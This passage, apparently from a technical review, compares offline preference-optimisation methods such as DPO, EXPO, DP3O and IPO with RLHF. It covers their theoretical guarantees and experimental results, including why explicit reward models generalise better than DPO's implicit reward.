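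In the earlier example, annotators compared only two of three responses. Of all the policies that minimise the DPO loss in that example, the extra term selects policy A, which leaves the unjudged response at 10%. Unlike HyPO, this method doesn't need samples from the current policy. It needs responses from the reference policy, but these can be stored and don't need labels.

However, the protection is weak against rare responses. Suppose a policy follows the reference half of the time and otherwise gives one particular response whose reference probability is one in a million. No reference response has lost more than half its probability, so the average log-probability has fallen by at most $\log 2\approx0.69$, but the coverage coefficient is about 250,000.

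The order of the choices also matters. A fully pessimistic learner picks a policy and then assumes the worst reward for that policy, but here the adversary picks the reward first. The two orders give the same result only under extra conditions, and Huang and colleagues note that the existing guarantees require a kind of convexity that language models don't have. They prove that without this convexity, the method can fail to achieve a guarantee that depends only on the comparison policy. The method also fails in the example where DPO converges at the rate $1/\log n$.

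Hu and colleagues propose two losses, which they call EXPO, for explicit preference optimisation. The first combines the same supervised term with a preference term, $\log\big(1+\pi(y_l\mid x)/\pi(y_w\mid x)\big)$, that leaves out the reference policy. The second fits the policy's odds to a weighted average of the reference policy's preferences and the annotators'. Neither loss needs samples from the trained policy. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO recovered those proportions when the penalty was very small, while DPO and IPO put almost all the probability on the first response. On AlpacaEval 2, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with the second loss had a length-controlled win rate of 20.3%, against 16.7% for DPO. Without the length correction, both scored 14.6%.

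### Squared or logistic loss

Agarwal and colleagues analyse many offline losses, each a function of the difference between two log-ratios. The losses differ in the shape of that function and in whether the ratios are taken relative to the reference policy. Their benchmark is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair separately. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, this policy is the KL-regularised optimum.

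The bound limits the KL divergence from the benchmark policy to the learned one. It grows with the excess loss (how far the learned policy's expected loss is above the minimum) and with a coverage constant, and it shrinks as the curvature of the loss increases. The proof first uses curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small error in the log-ratio differences on the labelled pairs. It then uses coverage to extend this result to the responses that the benchmark policy would give, and finally derives the bound on the KL divergence.

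The logistic loss becomes flat when the preferred response is already far ahead, so a policy can be badly wrong there with almost no excess loss. The squared loss used by IPO has the same curvature everywhere. The theorem requires coverage of only the benchmark policy, which seems to contradict the results on DPO's need for global coverage, but it also assumes a limit on the size of every log-probability. For the logistic loss, the curvature constant falls exponentially as that limit increases.

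To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting policy. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed stable. The logistic loss also lowered the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. By the end of training, the average log-ratio difference was about 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss, and the reported curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0 respectively. These values fit the theory, although the logistic loss was so flat partly because the policy had drifted so far.

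Dropping the reference policy from the squared loss made the summaries slightly but consistently worse. In the bound, the reference term affects only which policy is the benchmark and whether the policy class contains it. With the logistic loss, the version without the reference policy was slightly better than DPO early on. DPO overtook it only after about 5,000 steps, when both had already collapsed.

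The advantage of the squared loss doesn't carry over to every task. In Hu and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 experiment, IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 13.3%, below DPO's 16.7%. Agarwal and colleagues also concede that the squared loss corresponds to a less realistic model of annotators, in which the chance that a response is preferred rises linearly with the reward difference. The squared loss helps keep long training stable, but a developer who stops DPO near its peak may not need this.

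### Soft labels from a preference model

Other researchers have tried to get the gains of iterative training from a fixed dataset. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, observe that iterative DPO usually relies on a separate preference model to label new responses, whereas offline DPO has none. Their method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the stored pairs and uses it to relabel the same pairs with probabilities. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of $\hat p$, DP3O trains the policy towards a win probability of $(1-\alpha)\hat p+\alpha$, instead of DPO's target of 1.

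In the earlier example of two summaries, suppose the preference model correctly estimates A's chance of winning as 0.73. The DP3O loss on that pair is lowest when A leads in implicit reward by 1.0 with $\alpha=0$, or by about 1.9 with $\alpha=0.5$. The soft label sets a finite target for the lead, which a single hard label can't do. The preference model has no information beyond the original labels, but it can pool evidence from similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact soft labels reduce the variance of the training loss. Errors in $\hat p$ add a bias, so distillation isn't guaranteed to help.

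In the controlled experiment, a seven-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs in place of annotators, for about 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. The policies and the preference model each had 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO generated new responses in three rounds but took its labels from the preference model trained on the original pairs, so no method in the table received fresh labels. The win rate averages two comparisons, one against the starting policy and one against the dataset's preferred responses.

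| Method | Responses | Source of the preference signal | Win rate | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | Original labels | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | Stored | Preference model, soft labels | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | New | Policy's implicit reward | 66.8% | Not given |
| Iterative DPO | New | Preference model, hard labels | 72.7% | 2.67 |
| Iterative DP3O | New | Preference model, soft labels | 74.3% | Not given |

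DP3O closes only half of the gap, in 42% less time, although Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO. The fourth row supports their view that the preference model matters, since replacing it with the policy's implicit reward lowers the score by six points. The last row shows that new responses matter too, since they add more than six points to DP3O with the same preference model and the same labels for training it.

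DP3O overtakes iterative DPO when the labels are noisy. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O scored 59.6% and iterative DPO 54.4%. With 45% flipped, the scores were 39.9% and 11.3%. Iterative DPO treats the preference model's predictions as certain, so it trains repeatedly on that model's errors, which makes offline training the safer choice when labels are noisy.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and a DPO policy on randomly assigned labels, starting both from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. The DPO policy memorised the labels almost perfectly in three passes, while the preference model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. A network of that size could probably learn random labels eventually, so the test may reflect how quickly each model memorises under one training schedule more than what it can represent.

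DP3O is offline in that it uses no new responses or labels while training the policy. But it uses an explicit preference model, as RLHF does, so its success doesn't support the idea that such a model is unnecessary.

### A research agent trained on stored trajectories

Zhou and colleagues make the case for offline training on a harder problem, in which an agent searches the web over many steps to answer a question. They generated 66,000 questions, used proprietary models to produce trajectories, and kept 33,000 of these to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by imitation. The trained model then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which left about 21,000 pairs for DPO after filtering.

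The table compares the resulting model, OffSeeker, with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size whose training included online reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after imitation | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
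| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent wins on three benchmarks. OffSeeker also beats some larger agents trained with reinforcement learning, such as the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor, which scored 25.5 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. But reinforcement learning raised the score of the newer, 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 on that benchmark from 28.3 to 44.1. It changed DeepDive-9B's score from 15.7 to 15.1. The agents differ in their data and starting models, so these results can't isolate the effect of training online.

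Imitation produced most of OffSeeker's performance, and DPO then added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. Although the training is offline, its data are not fully independent of online methods. The DPO pairs are the agent's own attempts with newly collected judgements, much like the first round of online DPO, and the imitation data come from stronger models that may have learned through reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search fees during training at zero, but that figure excludes the searches needed to generate the trajectories. They have released the data, so other developers can avoid that expense.

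### What a better loss can't recover

Kim and colleagues' lower bound for learning from the reference policy's responses applies to all of these methods. χPO's guarantee is consistent with it, because the coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$ is large whenever the comparison policy often gives responses that the reference rarely gives. If the data don't contain the best response to a prompt, and its quality can't be inferred from its features, no choice of loss will let a method distinguish it from an equally rare bad response. A pessimistic method will avoid both, which prevents the harm from the bad response but also forgoes the improvement from the best one.

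When preferences don't follow a single reward, the goal is usually a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that covering only the comparison policy is then no longer enough, whatever the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues cite a related result by Swamy and colleagues, who show that minimising the DPO loss doesn't in general find the equilibrium.

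Both limits depend on which responses the annotators compared, and a developer can influence that before training starts. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using experimental design to choose the comparisons, as Kim and colleagues do in their second algorithm. Zhou and colleagues took a simpler approach with OffSeeker. They collected judgements on the agent's own attempts just before the DPO stage, so the fixed data covered what the policy was likely to do when that stage began.

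## The view that a reward is easier to learn than a policy

RLHF often produces a better policy than DPO even when the labels are fixed. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that this should be surprising. The labels are the only source of information about what annotators prefer. Fitting a reward model to them can lose some of this information but, by the data processing inequality, can't add any. Sampling from the policy adds none either, because the samples depend only on the policy's weights and a random number generator. Fresh labels would add information, so the puzzle concerns RLHF with a fixed reward model.

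A language model normally can't delete a bad token once it has written it. The usual argument for learning by trial and error, that a robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes by practising, therefore doesn't apply here.

The inequality limits what an ideal method could learn from the labels, and DPO may fall short of that limit. For instance, χPO and DPO can get very different results from the same data. We need to explain why fitting a reward first would help a learner use its labels better.

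### When the reward and policy classes match

Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward first makes no difference if the reward and policy classes match exactly. In the simplest version of the theorem, the reward class consists of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for every policy $\pi$ in the policy class, and an entropy bonus, which favours varied responses, replaces the KL penalty. If every stage finds an exact optimum, RLHF and direct maximum likelihood return the same set of policies.

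Both methods fit the same functions to the same labels, so if direct fitting gives the policy $\hat\pi$, the best-fitting reward is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, and the best policy for that reward is $\hat\pi$ again. Suppose direct fitting gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The matching reward model scores them −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and exponentiating those scores gives back the same probabilities.

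The earlier equivalence theorem needed unlimited labels, but this one holds for any dataset, regardless of its size or coverage. The version with a reference policy also requires the policy class to contain the distribution that fits the data best among all possible distributions. If each response appears in only one labelled pair, that distribution gives every rejected response a probability of zero, which a language model can approach but not reach.

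### Comparing the two routes on summaries

A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports experiments on why practice departs from the theorem, using Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. The policy and reward model are the same size, start from the same fine-tuned model and learn from the same human labels. In the second stage, the researchers sample 25 responses to each prompt, rank them with the reward model and apply the DPO loss to the highest- and lowest-ranked. They call this online DPO, but no annotator judges the new responses, so it is a form of RLHF that uses DPO's loss to update the policy. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 prompts. The table gives win rates over three random seeds.

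| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Reward-ranked samples from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward-ranked samples from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The fairest comparison is between one pass of DPO and reward-ranked samples from the fine-tuned model, because both start from the same policy and make the same number of updates. The reward-ranked samples do better by about six points at both sizes.

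Easier optimisation doesn't seem to explain this gap, since both methods minimise the same loss. The gap also doesn't seem to come from extra samples making a good policy easier to find, the way extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original clues determine the answer. Nearly tripling the number of training examples by adding prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

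The researchers also argue that staying closer to the reference policy can't fully explain RLHF's advantage, because both methods here use the same regulariser. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss restrains a policy only on the response pairs it trains on. Offline DPO's responses came from a variety of other policies, while the reward-ranked responses came from the policy being trained, before that training began. Better evidence for the researchers' claim is that adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, as HyPO does, doesn't close the whole gap between DPO and online methods.

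Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from labels on a wide range of responses. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset by having GPT-4o label responses sampled from the 1.4-billion-parameter fine-tuned model. DPO then had a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 58.8% for reward-ranked samples from the fine-tuned model and 65.2% for reward-ranked samples from the DPO policy. The researchers count the last result as evidence against this explanation, but that run also used the DPO policy as its new reference, so it could move further from the original model. Comparing DPO with reward-ranked samples from the fine-tuned model is fairer, and that gap fell from 6.4 points on the original data to 2.0, which is about the sampling error of a single win rate on 600 prompts. The source of the labelled responses may therefore matter a good deal, although the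 change of annotator could also have narrowed the gap.

The researchers don't rule out that reward models generalise better to new kinds of response, but they consider this explanation incomplete because reward models already do better on familiar ones. On held-out labels from the training distribution, where guessing gives a likelihood of 0.5, the smaller reward model scored 0.593, DPO's implicit reward scored 0.526, and an implicit reward without the reference policy scored 0.567. The training settings may account for some of the difference, since the reward model was trained with ten times the learning rate of the other two and for twice as many updates.

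### Why judging might be simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues keep the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking along its rows, columns and boxes, but solving one takes a search. Similarly, a reward might depend on a few properties of a finished summary, while the policy has to choose every word so that the summary has those properties.

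If a reward is easier to learn than a policy, RLHF has fewer policies to choose from than DPO. RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the labels, then finds the best policy for that reward, so it always produces a policy that is optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches the whole policy class, including policies that fit the labels but aren't optimal for any simple reward. The number of labels required to choose among candidates typically grows with the logarithm of their number, so if there are $2^{20}$ simple rewards and $2^{1000}$ policies, DPO could require 50 times as many labels.

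*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF restricted to simple rewards gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to the corresponding policies, if the policy class contains them all. But the theorem doesn't show that training will be restricted to simple rewards. When the reward and policy classes match, every policy has a corresponding reward, so neither method has fewer candidates to choose from. The argument therefore relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this tendency, and the argument doesn't depend on any particular one.

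Best-of-$K$ sampling gives some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When choosing among up to 25 summaries per prompt from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Larger reward models didn't improve the choices for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. These results suggest that a small network can represent a useful reward, but they don't measure how many labels it needs to learn one.

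### Making judging as hard as generating

If this explanation is right, RLHF's advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. The researchers tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment shortened the task to two-word summaries. If a response were a single token, the policy could calculate its probabilities directly from the rewards, with no need to plan ahead. Two-word summaries come close to this, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, and it also wrote the summaries that the models were compared against at test time. The fine-tuned model won 6.3% of comparisons and DPO won 21.9%. Further training on reward-ranked samples from the DPO policy raised the win rate to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with a gain of 9.6 points from the same step on ordinary summaries.

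They then made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. The models couldn't see the reference. A reward model would need access to its text to judge perfectly, and a policy with the same access could copy it. DPO scored 0.354, and 0.352 after further training on reward-ranked samples. A second pass of offline DPO scored slightly higher, at 0.358.

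Both results match the prediction, but other explanations could account for them. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. In the ROUGE-L test, the labelled responses came from the fine-tuned model, so the data matched the policy's starting point. A reward model that can't predict the hidden reference summary would also give poor feedback, however hard the policy's task was. Shi and colleagues instead interpret the ROUGE-L result as a case where the policy class is too weak to contain the optimum. A stronger test would vary how hard responses are to judge while keeping the response length and the source of the labelled responses the same.

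### How a policy can lose a reward's simplicity

Shi and colleagues prove that a difference in difficulty can arise even when the reward model and policy have the same number of features and neither class is too weak. (Their analysis of classes that are too weak is separate.) The reason is that a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before it knows what will follow. The optimal policy chooses the next token $y_t$ with probability

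$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If $y_t$ ends the response, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. Otherwise,

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\right).$$

The value function $q^*$ measures how good the response is likely to become after each possible token. It depends on both the reward and the reference policy, because it averages over the tokens that the reference policy would write next.

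Suppose a reply can open with "Yes" or "Perhaps", and its reward is 1 if it goes on to give a reason and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gives a reason 10% of the time after "Yes" and 90% of the time after "Perhaps". With $\beta=1$, the value of "Yes" is $\log(0.1e+0.9)\approx0.16$ and that of "Perhaps" is $\log(0.9e+0.1)\approx0.93$. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of "Perhaps" over "Yes" by about 2.2, although the reward doesn't depend on the opening word. If the reference policy were equally likely to give a reason after either word, the odds wouldn't change. DPO has to learn this adjustment to the opening word, whereas a reward model only has to recognise whether the reply gives a reason.

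This matters most when the reward is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ features affect it. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that a sparse reward can be learned from fewer labels. With $n$ labels, the best achievable squared error falls from order $d/n$ to order $k\log(d/k)/n$, even if the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter.

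Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward is sparse but the optimal policy isn't. Each response has two tokens, and only $k$ features of the first token directly affect the reward. The features of the second token are such that the value of continuing depends on all $d$ features of the first. The policy's weights for the first token must therefore equal the reward's sparse weights plus a dense vector from the value function. Both models already have the correct weights for the second token, so they only have to learn the first set. Leaving out constants, the mean squared errors in the reward differences on the labelled pairs satisfy

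$$\text{RLHF: at most }\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: at least }\frac{d}{n}.$$

With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=5$, the bounds are as follows.

| Labels | Upper bound for RLHF | Lower bound for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

With 10,000 labels, RLHF's error is provably smaller than DPO's. This is proved only below $n=d^2/(k\log d)$, or roughly 29,000 labels, where DPO's lower bound equals RLHF's upper bound. With more labels, such as 100,000, DPO's lower bound is below RLHF's upper bound, so the theorem doesn't establish which method is better.

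A better bound for RLHF could extend the separation. Under further conditions on how the features vary in the data, Yao and colleagues prove that the same kind of sparse estimator has an error of order $k\log d/n$. This is 0.0035 with 10,000 labels and 0.00035 with 100,000, about 29 times smaller than DPO's lower bound in both cases.

Shi and colleagues also prove a separation in the policies' suboptimality, but it covers a smaller range of label counts. Their upper bound for RLHF shrinks only as the fourth root of $k\log d/n$, while their lower bound for DPO still shrinks as $d/n$. If we ignore constants and factors that depend on the geometry of the data, the two bounds are equal at about 3,100 labels.

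### Where the statistical advantage comes from

In this construction, RLHF's advantage comes from a sparsity penalty, which pushes the reward model's weights towards zero. Without it, ordinary maximum likelihood would generally have an error of order $d/n$, like DPO's. Most developers don't add this penalty when they train a neural reward model, so the theorem applies to their practice only if training favours simple rewards without it.

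DPO could use a similar penalty in this example. Once the second token's weights are known, a developer can calculate the dense part of the policy's weights from the features and the reference policy, then penalise the policy's weights for differing from this dense vector instead of from zero. Substituting the policy's weights for the reward's shows that this gives the same estimate as RLHF. Shi and colleagues state their lower bound for any DPO estimator, but in their proof they treat the dense vector as unknown. For a real language model, nobody can calculate the value function exactly, so reinforcement learning may be the most practical way to turn a simple reward into the policy it implies.

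To test the statistical claim, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large as a reward model and as a DPO policy, using between 1,000 and 9,000 labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. One set of labels marked which response was better overall, and another marked which was safer. Both models had the same training settings and reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. On both sets of labels, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of labels fell.

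The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't show that sparsity is the cause. Nobody knows $k$ or $d$ for these preferences, so the range of 1,000 to 9,000 labels can't be compared with the 29,000 in the example. The experiment also measured how well each model learned the reward, without training a policy on the reward model. In later work, Razin and colleagues challenge the idea that implicit rewards do worse because generating is harder than judging.

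### What the argument assumes about preferences

Yao and colleagues defend sparsity with the example of someone choosing a smartphone, who may care mainly about price, camera quality and interface design, and hardly at all about where the phone was made. In their experiments on language-model preference data, methods designed for sparse rewards predicted preferences better than common baselines.

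But a preference that seems simple to a person may not be sparse in the features a network uses. Even if a reader cares only about factual accuracy, judging it may require knowledge of medicine, law or history, which could involve thousands of features. There may also be no single reward to learn when developers pool labels from many annotators, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge.

The argument is most plausible for long tasks whose results are easy to check. The researchers predict that RLHF's advantage will be greater for multi-turn conversations and for agents that have to plan ahead, though they tested neither. The argument is least plausible when judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it, as it may for difficult mathematics without a reference answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to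 judge its own answers. The training had limited success, and using the judge as a reward model didn't improve the policy. Their main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge for the same policy, and they conclude that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. For summaries, a reward model about a fifth of the policy's size had been enough.

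## The view that a policy makes a poor reward model

DPO's implicit reward can score any response to any prompt, so a policy trained with DPO can also be used as a reward model. It can start from the same language model as an explicit reward model and fit the same labels with the same loss, but several researchers have found that the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately than the explicit one. If they are right, RLHF may benefit from training the policy on a better reward, even when judging a response is no easier than generating one.

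### An early measurement

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of reward on six preference datasets, which cover chat, summaries and answers to questions. They trained each of three instruction-tuned models, with two or seven billion parameters, on each of three datasets separately, and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from the other five. They tuned the training settings separately for each kind of reward and used three random seeds. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and training set.

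| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| From the other five datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

On the other datasets, the explicit model scored higher in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Testing only on the training dataset would have shown no average difference.

The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with the two-billion-parameter model. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. In the other, they kept the same kind of prompt but tested on responses from a different language model. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

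In one exception, the two-billion-parameter model's implicit reward averaged 60.1% on RewardBench after training on human votes from Chatbot Arena, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. After training on either of the other two datasets, the explicit model was ahead by six or seven points.

### What one update does to each reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, look for the cause in how a single training step changes each kind of reward. An explicit reward model computes $\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the network's hidden representation of the prompt and the whole response, and $u$ is a vector of trained weights. Suppose that training changes only $u$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on one labelled pair then changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

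$$\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. The reward rises if the new response's representation is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Responses with similar meanings often have similar representations, so the step can also raise the reward of a paraphrase that shares no words with the preferred response.

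The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, and the network predicts each token from the text before it. The output layer has a separate weight vector for every token in the vocabulary. If training changes only this layer, the step changes the new response's implicit reward by approximately

$$\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_w)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{w,<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_l)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{l,<l}}\big\rangle\Big].$$

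The sums compare every token of the new response with every token of the training responses. Each comparison has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

$$\rho_{k,l}(v)=\mathbb 1[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi(v_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_t\pi(t\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<l}).$$

The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same. When they differ, it is likely to be negative if each token would have been plausible in the other's place. That is often true of synonyms, so a step that rewards one wording can penalise another with the same meaning.

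Suppose the possible replies to a prompt are "yes", "sure", "no" and "never", with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. An annotator prefers "yes" to "no". Suppose also that the explicit model represents "yes" as 1, "sure" as 0.9, "no" as −1 and "never" as −0.9, and that for the implicit reward, the prompt's representation has length 1. The table shows the changes after one step, leaving out the step size.

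| Reply | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Sure | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Never | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| No | −2.0 | −1.3 |

The implicit update makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. Because the probabilities must still add up to one, "sure" and "never" both become less likely by the same factor. The implicit reward has therefore learned nothing about which of them is better, while the explicit model has learned to prefer "sure". (In earlier work, Razin and other colleagues used a similar calculation to study how DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses.)

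### Responses made of new tokens

Razin and colleagues prove this under three assumptions. The hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, and both kinds of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent fits the training set perfectly in both cases. But if the test responses are tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. This is because the output weights of an unseen token receive no gradient, so the difference in reward between two such tokens stays at zero.

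The explicit model's accuracy depends on the representations. Its weights converge in direction to the max-margin separator, the weight vector that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that this separator ranks correctly. If the representations don't organise responses by the quality annotators care about, the model could do worse than guessing.

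Im and Li's guarantees for DPO don't conflict with this, because they cover new prompts whose two possible responses are the same as in training. In their formula for the speed of learning, a training pair has no effect on a new pair that shares no token with it.

Single-token responses are an extreme case because the policy assigns them probabilities from the prompt alone, so the network never processes the response. In a longer response, the probability of each token after the first depends on a representation of the response so far, which can carry information about its meaning. Training the whole network also changes the representations, which the theorem assumes are fixed. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters in their experiments.

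### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The first experiment used 80 training prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing replies, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". Averaged over four language models, the explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these replies perfectly, on training prompts and new ones. On reworded replies, the explicit model was still right every time, but the implicit one only 2% of the time.

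An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward nearly always scored the wrong reply higher, whereas the theorem predicts a tie. The choice of wording may explain the difference. Both reworded agreeing replies begin with "My", which also opens two of the four original disagreeing replies but none of the original agreeing ones. The implicit reward could have learned to penalise that opening, which would be a clear case of relying on a superficial cue. But with only two reworded replies of each kind, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary text.

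The second experiment trained six models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models and three random seeds.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
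| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit model ranks paraphrases and translations more accurately than the implicit reward does, as the theory predicts. But it was already 10.6 points ahead on the original responses. Paraphrasing leaves that gap almost unchanged, and translation narrows it to between three and five points, so the implicit reward loses no more accuracy from rewording than the explicit model does. Razin and colleagues reply that new responses from the same dataset already differ in wording from the training responses, so the original test is a mild version of the same shift.

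Training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, separated the two kinds of reward more clearly. Both reached 97% on held-out pairs, but on the mathematics part of RewardBench, which Razin and colleagues classify as similar content in different wording, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. On code, the implicit reward again did better, scoring 74.0% to the explicit model's 60.4%. They leave open why the implicit reward does better on some new subjects.

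These results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no average difference on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On UltraFeedback, their explicit models led by less than three points. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs instead of 2,000 and tuned each kind of reward separately, so more labels or better settings may close much of the gap on familiar kinds of response.

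Razin and colleagues tested other explanations. The pattern remained when they changed the learning rate or $\beta$, removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, or based the explicit reward on the average representation of all the response's tokens. They also tested a reward model that asks the language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback pairs and 66.7% on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit model than to the implicit reward. This variant keeps the language model's usual output layer but processes the whole response before scoring it, which suggests that the explicit model's advantage comes from scoring a finished response, not from having a separate reward layer.

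### Judging without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward doesn't have to learn to generate good responses in order to recognise them, which refutes another explanation of why a policy makes a poor reward model. Suppose we multiply the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then normalise. The implicit reward now ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, by a margin of exactly $\delta$. But the total probability of a correct response has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. If the reference policy answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the new policy does so at most once in about 45 million.

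To test this, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The training set had 1,000 graphs with ten vertices each, and each comparison paired a valid route with an invalid one. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked the pairs correctly 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%. The researchers also sampled one route per graph from the policy behind the implicit reward, and none was valid.

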